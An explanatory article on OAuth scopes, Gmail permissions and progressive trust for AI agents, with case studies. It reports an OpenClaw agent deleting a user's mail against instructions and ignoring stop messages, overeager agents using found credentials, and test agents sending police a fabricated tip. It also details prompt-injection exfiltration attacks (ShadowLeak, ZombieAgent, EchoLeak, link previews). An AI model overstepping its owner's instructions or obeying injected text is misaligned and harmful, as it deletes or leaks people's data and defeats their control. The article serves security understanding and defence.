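# Progressive trust and scoped permissions for AI agents with access to email, payments and credentials

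## What it means to give an AI agent access to your accounts

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, apps or a browser on a person's behalf. A chatbot can suggest a reply to a landlord's letter, but an agent with access to the mailbox can find the letter, write the reply and send it. Many people now give agents this kind of access. Meta's personal agent Muse became the most downloaded product in Apple's App Store soon after its release, according to CBS News' *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?*. The article describes Chris Franco, a marketing entrepreneur who had his agents search his Gmail inbox for receipts and list his subscriptions in a spreadsheet. Within ten minutes he had found a few that he no longer used, which he estimates would have taken him hours by hand.

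That errand requires reading mail, but not sending it or reading mail that arrives next year. Whether an agent can do those things anyway depends on the kind of access its user has given it.

The rest of this section uses the example of an assistant whose owner wants to give it more access gradually. At first it only reads email. Later it drafts replies, then sends them, and finally pays the bills that arrive.

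### Signing in as the user, or holding a token

One way for an assistant to get into a mailbox is to sign in with the owner's password or work in a browser where the owner is already signed in. The mail service then treats the assistant as the owner, so the assistant can do whatever the owner can do. Some products hide the password from the model (credential isolation), which protects the password but does not by itself limit what the assistant can do in the open session.

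Engineers knew the problems with giving outside apps a password long before AI agents. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012), the Internet Engineering Task Force's standard for delegated access, lists them. The app has to store the password, typically in readable form. It gets far more access than it needs, and the owner can't limit which parts of the account it can reach or for how long. To cut off one app, the owner must change the password, which cuts off all of them. A break-in at any of those apps exposes the password and everything it protects.

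OAuth is the second way in. The app gets a token, a string that the service issues so that software can use the account without the password. For an assistant that wants to read mail, the usual sequence runs like this:

1. The assistant sends the owner's browser to the mail service's authorization server, the machine that issues tokens. The request names the app and the scope it wants, meaning the stated limit of the access, in this case reading mail.
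2. The owner signs in on the mail service's own page and sees the request there. This is the consent screen. The assistant never handles the password.
3. If the owner agrees, the server sends the browser back to the assistant with an authorization code. The code works once, and Hardt recommends that it expire within ten minutes.
4. The assistant passes the code straight to the authorization server and receives an access token, which stands for a particular scope and lifetime.
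5. The assistant presents the access token whenever it asks for mail. The mail server checks it and hands over the messages.

The grant is the owner's recorded permission, and the app uses tokens to act on that permission. The server may grant less than the app requested, but it must then notify the app.

In Hardt's sample response, the access token lasts 3,600 seconds, or one hour. An assistant that needed its owner at the consent screen every hour could not work overnight, so the authorization server can issue a refresh token along with the access token. The assistant sends the refresh token only to that server and gets back a new access token with the same scope or a narrower one, without the owner being present. How long the access lasts therefore depends mainly on the life of the refresh token, not on the one-hour limit. A long-lived refresh token gives the assistant standing access,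 which stays open between tasks.

Services differ in how long an app can keep access before the user must sign in again. Spotify's *Introducing refresh token expiration* (2026) set a limit of six months, which applied to new apps from June 18, 2026 and to existing ones from July 20. Google's limit, according to Unified.to's *Why Google OAuth Returns* (2026), is six months of inactivity, so an assistant that checks the mail every morning would never reach it.

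The owner can also revoke the grant early, which stops its tokens from working. OAuth was meant to make this possible without a password change. But under Google's *Automatic OAuth 2.0 token revocation upon password change*, a new password also cuts off apps that hold tokens for reading mail.

### Four limits that move separately

"Access" covers at least four things: which data the agent can reach, which actions it can take, for how long, and whether it must ask first. A request that the user confirm an action before the agent takes it is an approval prompt. For the mail assistant, a cautious owner might choose something like this:

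| Stage | Data | Actions | Duration | Must it ask? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reads | Last month's mail | None beyond reading | One day | No |
| Drafts | Last month's mail | Saves drafts | One month | No |
| Sends | Whole mailbox | Sends mail | Six months | Before each message |
| Pays | Whole mailbox and one card | Sends mail, pays bills | Six months | Before each payment |

These settings are invented, and a real mail service may not offer limits this fine. Under OAuth, the service defines the list of scopes. If the list has no entry for "last month's mail", the owner can't grant access to only that mail.

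Each limit can be loosened separately, although the table makes them appear to loosen together. Suppose the owner of the reading assistant lets its grant run indefinitely to avoid reconnecting it. The assistant gains no new kind of data and no new action, but it can now read mail that arrives two years from now, and so can anyone who steals its refresh token in the meantime.

If the owner of an assistant that can send messages switches off its approval prompts, the assistant's token and scope stay the same. In the basic OAuth sequence, the owner approves access once, at the start, and is not asked to review individual messages. That review usually happens in the agent's own software, where the agent's maker can change it. In August 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, changed it for its programming agent without widening any user's scopes. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode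 is now the default in Claude Code*, an automatic classifier now screens each action in place of the prompts and is meant to block those that are irreversible, destructive or outside the user's own environment.

Computer security has traditionally relied on least privilege, the principle that a program should hold only the access its task requires. This works for an ordinary phone app because the app has a fixed job, so its developer can list the permissions in advance. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, point out that an agent has no fixed job. Their example is a browser agent that a user tells to comment on one numbered issue on GitLab, a site where programmers track their work. The agent should be able to open that issue and write in its comment box, but touch nothing else in the user's session. Those permissions are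 easy to state, but only once the user has typed the request.

Then the user asks for a summary of the same issue, and the permissions should change again. But the agent has now read text that other people wrote, which could influence any new estimate of which permissions it needs. Clearing the agent's context and starting over would be secure, as Christodorescu and colleagues note, but the agent would lose what it had learned about the task.

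An instruction to a mail assistant may not make clear how much access the task requires. "Sort things out with the landlord" might mean reading one thread, sending a reply or paying a deposit. One option is a step-up request, in which the assistant asks for wider permissions when a task first needs them. A tempting alternative is to grant full access on the first day.

### Why a mailbox is more than mail

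Read access would be harmless for many accounts, but email is different because password resets for other accounts arrive there. In Tom's Guide's *3 accounts you should think twice about letting an AI agent access*, Rishi Bhargava, co-founder of the identity-security company Descope, puts email first among the things to be careful with because an agent with access to the inbox can potentially reset the passwords for its owner's bank and shopping accounts. His company sells products in this area, so he has an interest in raising the alarm, but the mechanism he describes is the ordinary way to reset a forgotten password.

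A consent screen that lists only "read mail" understates what the owner is handing over, because an assistant that can read the inbox can also read password-reset links. If it also has a browser, it can request them. Sites that require a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, make this harder, but few people could say offhand which of their accounts require one.

### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

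Strangers can also send email to a mailbox, and an assistant that reads it might follow their instructions instead of its user's. Prompt injection is text placed in a page, email or file that an agent mistakes for instructions. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's AI system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the system to approve it, and the system may follow that instruction.

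His title draws a comparison with an old attack on databases, in which text typed into a web form runs as a command. Programmers can fully prevent that attack because a database can keep commands and data strictly apart. A language model can't separate them, because it receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the stranger's CV as one stretch of text and predicts what comes next. David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever completely fix this weakness, and suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy".

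The term "confused deputy" comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which tells a nearly true story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare had given its compiler, a program that translates other programs into runnable form, permission to write to a system directory so that it could record usage statistics there. The same directory held the company's billing records. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The user had no permission to write to that file, but the operating system checked the compiler's permission and let it overwrite the billing information.

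No single check malfunctioned. Hardy traced the problem to the compiler, which held both its own authority and its user's but had no way to indicate which it was using. He proposed bundling each file reference with the permission to use it, so that users could pass along only access they already had.

A mail assistant that acts on a stranger's email is in the same position as the compiler, because the request comes from the stranger and the authority from the owner. The mail service checks the token and finds it valid. Hardy's remedy is hard to apply here, since the compiler's two sources of authority could be separated in its code, while a model receives everything as text. For this reason, David C wants ordinary software outside the model to set the firm limits on what the system can do. He also cites a rule from a public exchange between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista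 that a model's privileges should drop to those of the person whose text it is processing. A stranger can't send mail from your account, so an assistant processing a stranger's mail couldn't either. The rule is attractive, but it would prevent much of what people want a mail assistant to do.

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, identifies three conditions that together let an attacker steal data through prompt injection: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. An agent with all three can read an attacker's request, fetch the private data and send it to the attacker. Removing any one of the three prevents this theft.

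The mail assistant meets two of the three conditions from its first day, since the mailbox is private and strangers can write to it. It meets the third once it has permission to send. Willison imagines an email that gets an assistant to forward its owner's password resets to an attacker and then delete them from the inbox. The attacker would get into the owner's other accounts, and the owner might never see the reset emails.

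An assistant that can only draft messages may be safe, but it is easy to overlook ways that data can leave the account. In May 2026 Willison described a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, an agent that could email its own user without approval. Those emails could contain images from outside websites, and loading such an image can send information out. An attacker could use this to obtain download links to the user's stored files, because emails to the user were exempt from approval. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which reached ordinary ChatGPT accounts in June 2026, addresses this part of the problem by limiting outbound network requests. Injected text can still distort an answer in this mode, but there are fewer ways for data to get out.

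Willison's three conditions describe data theft, but stealing money requires less. If an assistant can pay by card, an attacker can steal money with a convincing fake invoice, without involving any private data.

Newer models do seem harder to fool. In a test that Anthropic commissioned in July 2026, no injections succeeded against its latest models in Claude Code's auto mode. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that in August the security researcher Johann Rehberger published an attack that worked against one of those models in most of a handful of runs. Rehberger acknowledges that his sample is tiny, but one working attack shows that the July result doesn't guarantee that injections will fail.

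### When nobody is attacking

An agent can also do damage without an attacker. An Anthropic engineering post from March 2026 sorts harmful agent actions into four causes, of which prompt injection is only one. Another is an honest mistake, such as mistaking a shared resource for a test copy. A third is a misaligned model that pursues a goal of its own, which Anthropic said at the time it did not see in practice. The fourth is "overeager behavior". According to gu-log (2026), a blog that summarised the post, an overeager agent understands the goal and tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised, for example by using a credential it finds or deleting something in its way. An overeager mail assistant asked to summarise the week's bills might also pay them.

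Tom's Guide reports that agents Anthropic was testing took unauthorised actions on government websites and sent the Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved homicide. The article doesn't mention an attacker.

The two kinds of failure call for partly different defences. A filter for malicious text won't flag an honest request to summarise the bills, and blocking ways to send data out won't stop an overeager assistant from deleting mail. Narrow scopes help in both cases. If a grant doesn't include permission to send mail, the assistant can't use it to send mail, whether the attempt comes from an attacker's instructions or the assistant's own misjudgment.

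### Where "progressive trust" comes from

Progressive trust, for an agent, means giving it little access at first and widening the access as evidence of good conduct accumulates. In an annotated reading list, Christopher Allen (2024) dates his use of the term to the mid-1990s, when he was working on the encryption that protects web connections, and his first article on the idea to 2004. He calls his December 2022 essay, *A New Approach to Building Trust in Decentralized Systems*, his most comprehensive article on it so far. The essay describes trust as something that people build by degrees. Two strangers at a conference chat, find that they know some of the same people, check a few of each other's claims, and only later take on obligations. Allen argues that software tends to offer only a yes or no instead.

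Allen had in mind two parties who each choose how much to reveal. With an agent, the user grants access and gets only a record of the agent's behavior in return. Three months of sensible drafts are a decent reason to let the mail assistant send email if the concern is mistakes or overeagerness, since those come from the assistant's own tendencies and would probably have shown up in the drafts. The drafts are a much weaker reason if the concern is prompt injection. If no attacker wrote to the mailbox in those three months, the record contains no evidence of how the assistant would respond to an attack.

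## OpenClaw: a personal agent with full access from the first day

OpenClaw is an open-source personal agent that runs on its user's own computer and takes requests through chat apps. The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger launched it in November 2025 as Clawdbot. He renamed it Moltbot after Anthropic complained that the name sounded like Claude, then OpenClaw at the end of January 2026. According to *ИИ-агент или угроза?* (2026), a history of the project's security problems in the Russian magazine Xakep, Steinberger admits that he built it in a few weeks with AI-written code, without much testing or thought for security.

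It spread quickly anyway. On GitHub, where programmers share code, it collected more than 85,000 stars (a kind of bookmark) in about a week, according to Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* (2026). In February the total reached 200,000 and Steinberger joined OpenAI, which promised to keep supporting the project through a foundation, according to Fort's report at the time, *AISLE Becomes the #1 Source for OpenClaw Security Disclosures*. Stars measure interest, so the number of people who run OpenClaw is less certain.

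### Where it runs and what it can reach

OpenClaw is built around the gateway, a program that stays running on the user's machine. When the user sends a WhatsApp message asking what mail came in overnight, the gateway passes it to a language model. The model responds with a tool call, which the gateway carries out on the user's machine. The model usually runs elsewhere, though users can choose one that runs on their own machine. Xakep gives Anthropic's Claude Opus as the default.

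The tools include a browser, the computer's files, email and the command line. The command line matters most because an agent that can run any command can do nearly everything its user can do on that computer. The agent can also schedule jobs that continue after the conversation ends, so it can use its access at any hour.

OpenClaw needs keys and tokens to use all these services. It stores them in files on the same computer, and Cloud Security Alliance warned that these files were not encrypted. Anyone who can read the disk can read the keys. The keys are often not isolated from the agent either, because it can open any plain-text credential in a file that its tools can reach, according to OpenClaw's *Secrets management*.

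By April 2026, a default installation also let the agent run commands without asking. OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* calls this "YOLO" mode, which applies unless the user tightens the settings. A sandbox, which isolates a program from the rest of the machine, was available but off by default.

### Summer Yue's inbox

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, works on getting AI systems to do what people intend. She had OpenClaw manage a test inbox for weeks and came to trust it with small tasks, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. Then she connected her real inbox. She told the agent to suggest what it would archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to" (TechBriefly, 2026).

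The agent started deleting mail and continued even after Yue sent it messages from her phone telling it to stop. "I had to RUN to my Mac mini like I was defusing a ..." she wrote on February 23, in a post that ForkLog's *OpenClaw AI Agent Runs Amok, Deletes Meta Researcher's Emails* reproduces. The agent was running on the Mac mini, and she killed its processes by hand, according to Particle's *Meta AI Safety Director Says OpenClaw Agent Deleted Hundreds of Emails*. Her screenshots show the agent acknowledging afterwards that it had violated her instructions.

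TechBriefly reports a loss of more than 200 emails. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records only that the agent "attempted to delete" mail. Both rely on Yue's own account.

Yue thought the agent had lost her instruction during context compaction. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a long session fills that space, the agent's software compresses the older text and continues from the shorter version. She thought her real inbox had triggered this because it was much larger than the test one.

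That account is plausible, but Yue did not claim to be certain of it. When someone on X suggested that other instructions might have told the agent to be proactive, she replied that she had deleted all the ones she could find but had perhaps missed something, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

Yue had practised a form of progressive trust by giving the agent a low-stakes inbox, watching it for weeks and then widening its access. But if her explanation is right, the test inbox was too small to cause the failure. The trial gave her evidence that the agent sorted mail sensibly, but not that it would retain her instruction after a compaction. Her trial missed the mistake even though no attacker was involved, and trial periods ought to be good at catching mistakes of that sort.

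### An instruction and an enforced limit

Yue's rule was a sentence in a conversation, so it could work only while it remained in the model's input and the model followed it. The rule did not change the agent's ability to delete her mail.

An enforced limit is different because ordinary software applies it outside the model. With a read-only token, for example, the mail service would have rejected the deletions whether or not the model still had Yue's rule.

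OpenClaw's security guidance describes instructions in the prompt as "soft guidance only" and uses "hard enforcement" only for controls such as tool restrictions and sandboxing. OpenClaw's *Policy as code* gives the example of a read-only session, in which the software removes the tools for writing and editing files and blocks commands. This restriction protects files, but a mailbox would need its own limit.

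Saving Yue's rule in the agent's long-term memory might have helped, though the model would still have had to follow it. OpenClaw keeps that memory in text files, so the software could have supplied the rule again after a compaction.

The same distinction explains why Yue ran to the Mac mini. A message saying "stop" is more text for the agent to process, and the agent may not act on it. When a user kills the process, the operating system ends it regardless of what the model would have done next. If the agent was using an OAuth grant, Yue could also have revoked it from her phone.

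An approval prompt can also be an enforced limit if the software holds the action until the user answers. OpenClaw's prompts cover commands run on the computer, so they could catch a deletion made through a command-line mail program, but not necessarily one made by clicking in a browser.

A limit is also weak if the agent can change it, so OpenClaw stops the agent's settings tool from rewriting the approval rules for commands. But without a sandbox, an agent that can run unrestricted commands may have other ways around a limit.

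### What researchers found exposed

Soon after the project became popular, Jamieson O'Reilly of the security company Dvuln checked several dozen internet-facing instances by hand. According to Xakep, he found eight completely open. A stranger could have used them to collect keys and OAuth tokens, read old conversations and run commands. One instance exposed enough for a visitor to gain full access to its owner's account on Signal, the encrypted messaging app.

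The gateway trusted connections from its own computer, and this boundary failed for some users who had placed another program in front of the gateway to relay traffic from the internet. With the wrong settings, all that traffic appeared to come from the gateway's own computer, so the gateway trusted it.

Keeping the gateway off the internet didn't fully solve this. In February 2026, Oasis Security reported a flaw that could have let a malicious website take complete control of a local agent (The Hacker News, *ClawJacked Flaw Lets Malicious Sites Hijack Local OpenClaw AI Agents via WebSocket*, 2026). The user's browser runs on the same computer as the gateway, and the gateway again applied weaker checks to local connections. The maintainers fixed the flaw in less than 24 hours, in a version released on February 26.

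A later scan found that about 63% of the instances reachable from the internet required no authentication, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Популярний ШІ може розкрити паролі і листування*, an April 2026 report that draws on Ars Technica. The proportion was much lower in O'Reilly's check, but that was a small sample examined by hand, so the two results don't establish a trend. The 63% also excludes installations that weren't reachable from the internet, so it isn't the share of all users at risk. The total number of open instances is even less clear, as Xakep refers to thousands in its introduction and hundreds of thousands in a heading.

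Other attackers used ClawHub, the public registry of OpenClaw add-ons. The add-ons are called skills, and they are folders of instructions and scripts that teach the agent new tasks. Kaspersky's *Don't get pinched* found that nobody moderated the uploads. Researchers identified 341 malicious skills, and by February the count had passed 800, roughly 20% of the registry, according to Auth0's *OpenClaw's Credential Problem Is Not a Secrets Problem*.

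The main target of that campaign was the plain-text file where OpenClaw kept its keys. Every skill could read it, so a skill for planning trips could read keys for services unrelated to travel. Auth0 has a commercial reason to stress this problem because it sells software for managing this kind of access, but the Cloud Security Alliance describes the same unencrypted storage. The figure of 800 counts listings and doesn't show how many people installed one or how many keys the attackers obtained. Xakep's history also includes infostealers, malware that collects saved data, aimed at OpenClaw agents.

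### What the maintainers changed and what they kept

OpenClaw's maintainers state in their guidance that no "perfectly secure" configuration exists, and they advise users to start with the smallest access that works and widen it as they gain confidence. O'Reilly later became the project's security adviser. Infosecurity Magazine's *What CISOs Should Know (And Do) About OpenClaw* reports that he answered "by no means" when asked about giving an OpenClaw agent "unfettered access to my business".

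OpenClaw's guidance defends letting the agent run commands without asking for approval. It calls this "intentional UX", a deliberate choice about the user experience, and rejects the idea that it is a vulnerability by itself. OpenClaw assumes one trusted person per gateway, and on that assumption the agent is only doing what its owner could do anyway. The weakness is that the owner's email can't be trusted in the same way, and the guidance acknowledges that it can carry prompt injection even when only the owner can message the agent.

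The project has added a good many controls since February:

- OpenClaw scans plugins, which are add-ons that run inside the gateway, and blocks installation when it finds a critical problem. The maintainers still tell users to treat a plugin as untrusted code.
- Users can replace plain-text keys with references to a protected store. The protection is incomplete until they have also removed the old copies.
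- A command sent explicitly to the sandbox now fails if no sandbox exists. In February, according to documentation from OpenClaw, such a command ran directly on the computer when sandbox mode was off.
- An optional "auto" mode sends commands outside the user's approved list to a second model, which can allow a low-risk one or refer it to the user.
- Version 2.0, released at the end of August, stops a network installation that would expose the agent without authentication, according to Help Net Security's *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite*.

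In September OpenClaw published the results of an audit by the security firm Trail of Bits. The auditors confirmed 24 vulnerabilities, two of them high-severity and none critical, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), a machine-written summary of the announcement. The maintainers fixed the problems that needed action. One lesson was that a long-running agent must lose access as soon as the user withdraws it, even mid-task.

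The defaults for commands and the sandbox have barely changed. The table combines OpenClaw's *The trust boundary*, from September 2026, with guidance from May on unknown senders and stored keys.

| Part of the setup | Default |
| --- | --- |
| Connections to the gateway | From the same computer only |
| Messages from unknown senders | Ignored until the owner approves the sender |
| Commands on the computer | Run without approval |
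| Sandbox | Off |
| Stored keys | Plain text works; protected references are optional |

OpenClaw is therefore fairly strict about who can reach the agent but permissive about what it can do. OpenClaw's *Permission modes* recommends auto mode for programming agents, but the maintainers haven't made it the default. OpenClaw's *Safer Than YOLO* explains that they want to test auto mode in public first, and to protect people without taking choices away from them.

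### The case for broad access

Many users installed OpenClaw for its broad access. Its makers advertised it as "the AI that actually does things", and Palo Alto Networks says it can send email, shop, manage a calendar and edit files.

Help Net Security describes a typical job in which the agent watches a mailbox for security notices from suppliers and sends a Telegram message when one names a product the user runs. Even this small task involves two services and requires standing access, because a notice can arrive at any time.

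The secure configuration that the maintainers suggest as a starting point for cautious users gives some support to this view. It turns off commands, file tools and automation, leaving mostly an assistant that exchanges messages, without much of what attracted people to OpenClaw. Users can turn tools back on one at a time, but they have to know which ones a job requires.

Some owners also run the agent on a separate computer, often a Mac mini. This is a sensible way to protect the files on their main computer, but it doesn't protect online accounts that the agent can reach from the second one. Yue's agent ran on a Mac mini and still had access to her inbox.

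The case for broad access is strongest for connecting several services and leaving them connected, and weaker for actions that are hard to undo. The supplier-notice job needs permission to read mail and message the owner, but not to delete anything. Yue wanted the agent to delete things only after she had approved its list, so read access would have been enough until then.

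## Gmail: what email permissions limit and what they leave open

Gmail offers a read-only scope, which would have protected Yue's inbox. Google's developer documentation lists all of Gmail's scopes, and six of them matter most for a mail assistant.

| Scope | What the app can do | Google's category |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Metadata | See labels and headers, but not the body of a message | Restricted |
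| Read-only | See messages and settings | Restricted |
| Send | Send mail | Sensitive |
| Compose | Manage drafts and send mail | Restricted |
| Modify | Read, write and send mail, but not erase it without going through the trash | Restricted |
| Full access | Read, write, send and permanently delete all mail | Restricted |

Headers include the sender, the date and the subject line. With the metadata scope, an assistant could tell its owner that the landlord wrote on Tuesday about the deposit, but not what he wanted. It could see that a password-reset email had arrived but couldn't read the link inside, so the owner's other accounts are much safer under this scope than under read-only.

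The modify scope lets an assistant move mail to the trash, where the owner can still find it. Full access also lets it erase mail immediately, a difference that matters mostly when something goes wrong. Google tells developers to request full access only if their app needs to erase mail immediately.

The compose scope is the easiest to misread, because its name suggests only writing but it also allows sending. Google's reference page for the command that sends a draft lists compose among the scopes that allow it. Gmail therefore has no scope that lets an assistant save drafts but not send them. If an assistant with the compose scope only saves drafts, something other than the scope is preventing it from sending them.

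Google's own Gmail connector for AI agents uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking models to outside tools. The setup in Google's *Configure the Gmail MCP server* requests the read-only and compose scopes, but the server has a tool only for creating drafts, not for sending them. The server enforces this limit rather than the token, so someone who stole the token could probably send mail through Gmail's regular API. Google could also add a sending tool later without asking the user for a wider scope.

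An owner can avoid the problem by granting only read access and having the assistant write drafts in the chat window, but then has to copy each one into Gmail.

### Limits by sender, label or date

None of the scopes on Google's list limits access to one sender, label, date range or thread. An app can filter by these when it searches, and Google's *Searching for Messages* gives the example of a query for mail the user sent in January 2014. But the app chooses the query each time, and the same token works with a different query or with none. A developer could limit the model by putting the filter in code the model can't change, though the owner would have to trust the developer to keep it there.

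The metadata scope doesn't allow these searches, according to Google's *Method* page for listing messages. To find last week's mail from the landlord, an assistant would have to fetch the message list, at most 500 messages at a time, and check the headers itself.

The nearest thing to a narrower grant is a set of scopes for add-ons, small programs that run inside Gmail. Some of these scopes let an add-on view messages only while it is running or when the user interacts with it. They suit a button that summarises the open email, but not an assistant that checks the mailbox overnight.

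Google Drive offers finer control than Gmail because a user can give an app access to individual files. Google's *Requesting Minimum Scopes* covers cases where reviewers ask a developer to use that option instead of a broader one. Choosing emails one by one would be tedious, since new ones arrive all day, but a scope limited to a single label seems feasible. The owner could then create a "landlord" label and share only the emails under it.

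### Google's review of apps

A developer has to pass a review before their app can ask the general public for a restricted scope. The app must fit one of the uses Google approves for Gmail data, which include mail programs, backup tools, productivity tools such as AI summaries, and services that track parcels or travel plans from the user's mail.

The developer also has to explain why a narrower scope would not be enough and submit a video showing the consent screen and how the app uses each scope, according to Google's *Restricted scope verification*. If the app can access the data through a server, an outside assessor approved by Google must examine the app at least once every 12 months. Google's *Security Assessment* describes this as a check that the app can handle data securely and delete it on request. The full process can take several weeks.

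An app that asks only for the send scope gets a lighter review, which Google estimates takes about ten business days. An app that can send email in your name is therefore easier to approve than one that can read only your subject lines. This makes more sense if the main worry is a developer harvesting people's mail than if it is a stranger getting an agent to write to your boss.

Google's policy does include some rules for agents. Developers must protect against prompt injection, using Google's Model Armor filter or another product, though the policy sets no standard for how well the protection must work. They must not request access for features they haven't built yet, and where possible they should make a step-up request for more access when a feature needs it. The policy also gives confirmation of individual tool calls as an example of asking for access in context.

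Google exempts apps from the review if they are still in testing, are for use inside one organisation, or are used only by the developer and a few people the developer knows personally. An OpenClaw owner who registers a private app to connect his own mailbox would probably be exempt. The review therefore covers commercial assistants with many users but can leave out home-made setups with very broad access.

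Even for the apps it covers, the review mainly concerns the developer's conduct and security. It can't examine emails that strangers send afterward.

### ShadowLeak

*ShadowLeak*, by the security company Radware, describes how a single email of that kind made ChatGPT's research agent leak personal data from a connected mailbox in 2025. The agent, Deep Research, which OpenAI launched that February, spends five to thirty minutes reading sources and then writes a report. Users can connect Gmail so that it reads their mail as well as the web.

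The data moved in four steps:

1. The attacker sent an email that looked like routine office business but contained instructions for the agent, which the attacker could hide from a human reader.
2. The user asked Deep Research to study the day's mail. The user did not have to open the attacker's email or click on anything.
3. The agent read the mailbox, which held both the attacker's email and a genuine one with an employee's name and home address.
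4. The agent followed the attacker's instructions and requested a page from a website that the attacker controlled. The web address it requested contained the employee's details.

A website can record every address that visitors request from it, so the attacker only had to look at the site's records. ChatGPT did not ask the user to confirm the request and showed no sign of it on the screen. The request came from OpenAI's computers, so a company that monitored its employees' machines and network would not have seen it.

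Radware's first attempts failed because the agent recognised them as malicious. The researchers kept revising the email until it worked every time in repeated tests, though they don't say how many tests they ran. The model's training therefore gave some protection, but not against an attacker who could keep trying. Radware had a commercial interest in the result because it was recruiting testers for a product that protects agents, but OpenAI accepted the finding.

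Radware reported the flaw on June 18, 2025. OpenAI fixed it in early August without telling the researchers, and marked it resolved on September 3. Radware made it public on September 18, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Click Vulnerability in ChatGPT's Agent Enables Silent Gmail Data Theft*. The finding shows the attack was possible, but *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that it isn't evidence of a campaign against real victims.

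The same work describes EchoLeak, a similar flaw that Aim Security found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to an organisation's mail and documents. One email could make Copilot retrieve other data and put it into a request that the attacker could observe. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Microsoft fixed the flaw and reported no known attacks on customers.

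According to Radware, the data leaked in EchoLeak when the user's screen loaded something from the attacker, such as an image, whereas in ShadowLeak the agent itself made the request that sent the data out.

### Why read-only access was enough

Radware doesn't say which scope ChatGPT held, but the attack only required permission to read email. The agent didn't send, change or delete any email. Gmail received a valid request for messages and supplied them, as it would have under a read-only grant.

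The leak came afterwards, when the agent used its browser. Gmail's scopes govern what an app can do in Gmail, so they did not restrict the browser. The browser gave the agent a way to communicate with the outside, the last of Willison's three conditions for data theft.

A "read-only" scope prevents an app from altering the mailbox or sending mail from it. It doesn't restrict where a message goes once the app has a copy, although people could easily take "read-only" to mean that their mail stays in the mailbox.

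### OpenAI's fix and the next leak

OpenAI therefore had to restrict the browser. According to Radware's *ZombieAgent*, ChatGPT could then open web addresses only exactly as it received them, so it could no longer add private data to them.

Zvika Babo, one of the ShadowLeak researchers, found a way around this rule. The agent could still leak information by choosing which addresses to open, without altering any of them. Babo reported the problem on September 26, 2025, and OpenAI fixed it on December 16. Radware published the finding on January 8, 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data*.

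Later that month, OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) described a stricter check, under which the agent may open an address automatically only if a separate program that scans the public web has already recorded that exact address. The program has no access to users' conversations or accounts, so a recorded address is unlikely to contain a particular user's secrets. If an address is not on record, the agent has to try another site or the user sees a warning first. The check also covers searches and page visits in Deep Research, according to OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection*.

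Although a list of trusted websites would have been simpler, OpenAI considered it inadequate because a trusted site can redirect the agent to an untrusted one. It also worried that a strict list would produce so many warnings that people would learn to click through them.

OpenAI presents the new check as a defence only against private data leaking through the address itself. *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red, suggests also stopping the agent from visiting the same address repeatedly in one session. According to the post, small leaks would probably still be possible even then, and some developers at OpenAI might not know about the check and so might leave it out of what they build.

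Data can also leak through software outside the agent. Early in 2026 PromptArmor described leaks through link previews in chat apps such as Telegram and Slack. When a message contains a link, the app may contact the website to prepare a preview. If an attacker has induced the agent to put private data in the link, the preview request sends the data out as soon as the agent replies, before anyone clicks. PromptArmor found that OpenClaw was exposed by default when used through Telegram. A check on the agent's browser would not catch this, because the chat app makes the request.

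### Which narrower grant would have worked

Gmail's existing metadata scope would have stopped ShadowLeak as Radware demonstrated it, because the hidden instructions and the employee's address were both in the bodies of emails, which the scope doesn't let an agent read. But the agent also couldn't have done the user's task, which was to report what the emails said.

The table compares this with limits that Gmail's scopes don't provide. The agent's developer could impose some of these limits in software, and the user can control web access if the product lets them turn it off.

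| Limit | Would it have stopped the leak? | Cost to the task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Metadata only | Yes | The agent can't read the emails |
| Today's mail only | No, if both emails arrived that day | The agent can't consult older mail |
| Known senders only | Yes, unless the attacker used a known sender's account | The agent misses mail from new contacts |
| One thread that the user picks | Yes, unless the attacker could write to it | The user has to find the thread first |
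| No web access while reading mail | Yes | The report can't draw on the web |

The date limit does the least to stop this attack, because an attacker can send a new email at any time. It would still reduce the damage, because an agent that can read only one day's mail can't leak older messages.

Limiting the agent to email from known senders looks better. In Radware's example, the user wanted information about a process for new employees, which would mostly come from colleagues. But if the user were waiting to hear from prospective landlords, the limit would keep the agent from reading the messages they needed.

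Filtering senders also fails if the harmful instructions come from outside the mailbox. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent* describes an agent that checks its user's calendar and email, then looks for a restaurant. A malicious comment on a web page contains instructions to fetch a password-reset code from Gmail and send it to another site. The attack might work even if every email in the mailbox came from a trusted sender.

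Turning off web access would help in both cases. In Radware's example, the user would have lost little by doing so if the answers were in their mail. For the restaurant, the user could first ask for the free dates, then disconnect Gmail and start a separate search with only the date and the number of guests. That takes an extra minute, and the agent that reads strangers' web pages never has access to the mailbox. On the same help page, OpenAI similarly advises users to enable only the apps a task needs and to avoid requests like "Check my email and handle everything."

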